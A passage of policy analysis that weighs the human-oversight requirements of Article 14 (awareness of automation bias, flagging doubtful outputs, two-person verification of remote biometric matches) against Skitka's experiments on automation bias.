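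Taken alone, the awareness clause requires roughly what Skitka's briefing provided, which reduced only commission errors. A paragraph about automation bias in the manual might help less, since Skitka's students heard the briefing just before they started work.

Other parts of Article 14 could do more. For example, a system that shows which of its answers are doubtful would help people interpret its output and decide when to override it. But the article sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer could satisfy the wording without testing whether they catch any.

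For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because the pairs in Skitka's experiment worked side by side and were no better than individuals. Two officers who compare the faces without knowing each other's answer could provide a second check, but both would still know that the computer had reported a match, which could lead them to make the same mistake.
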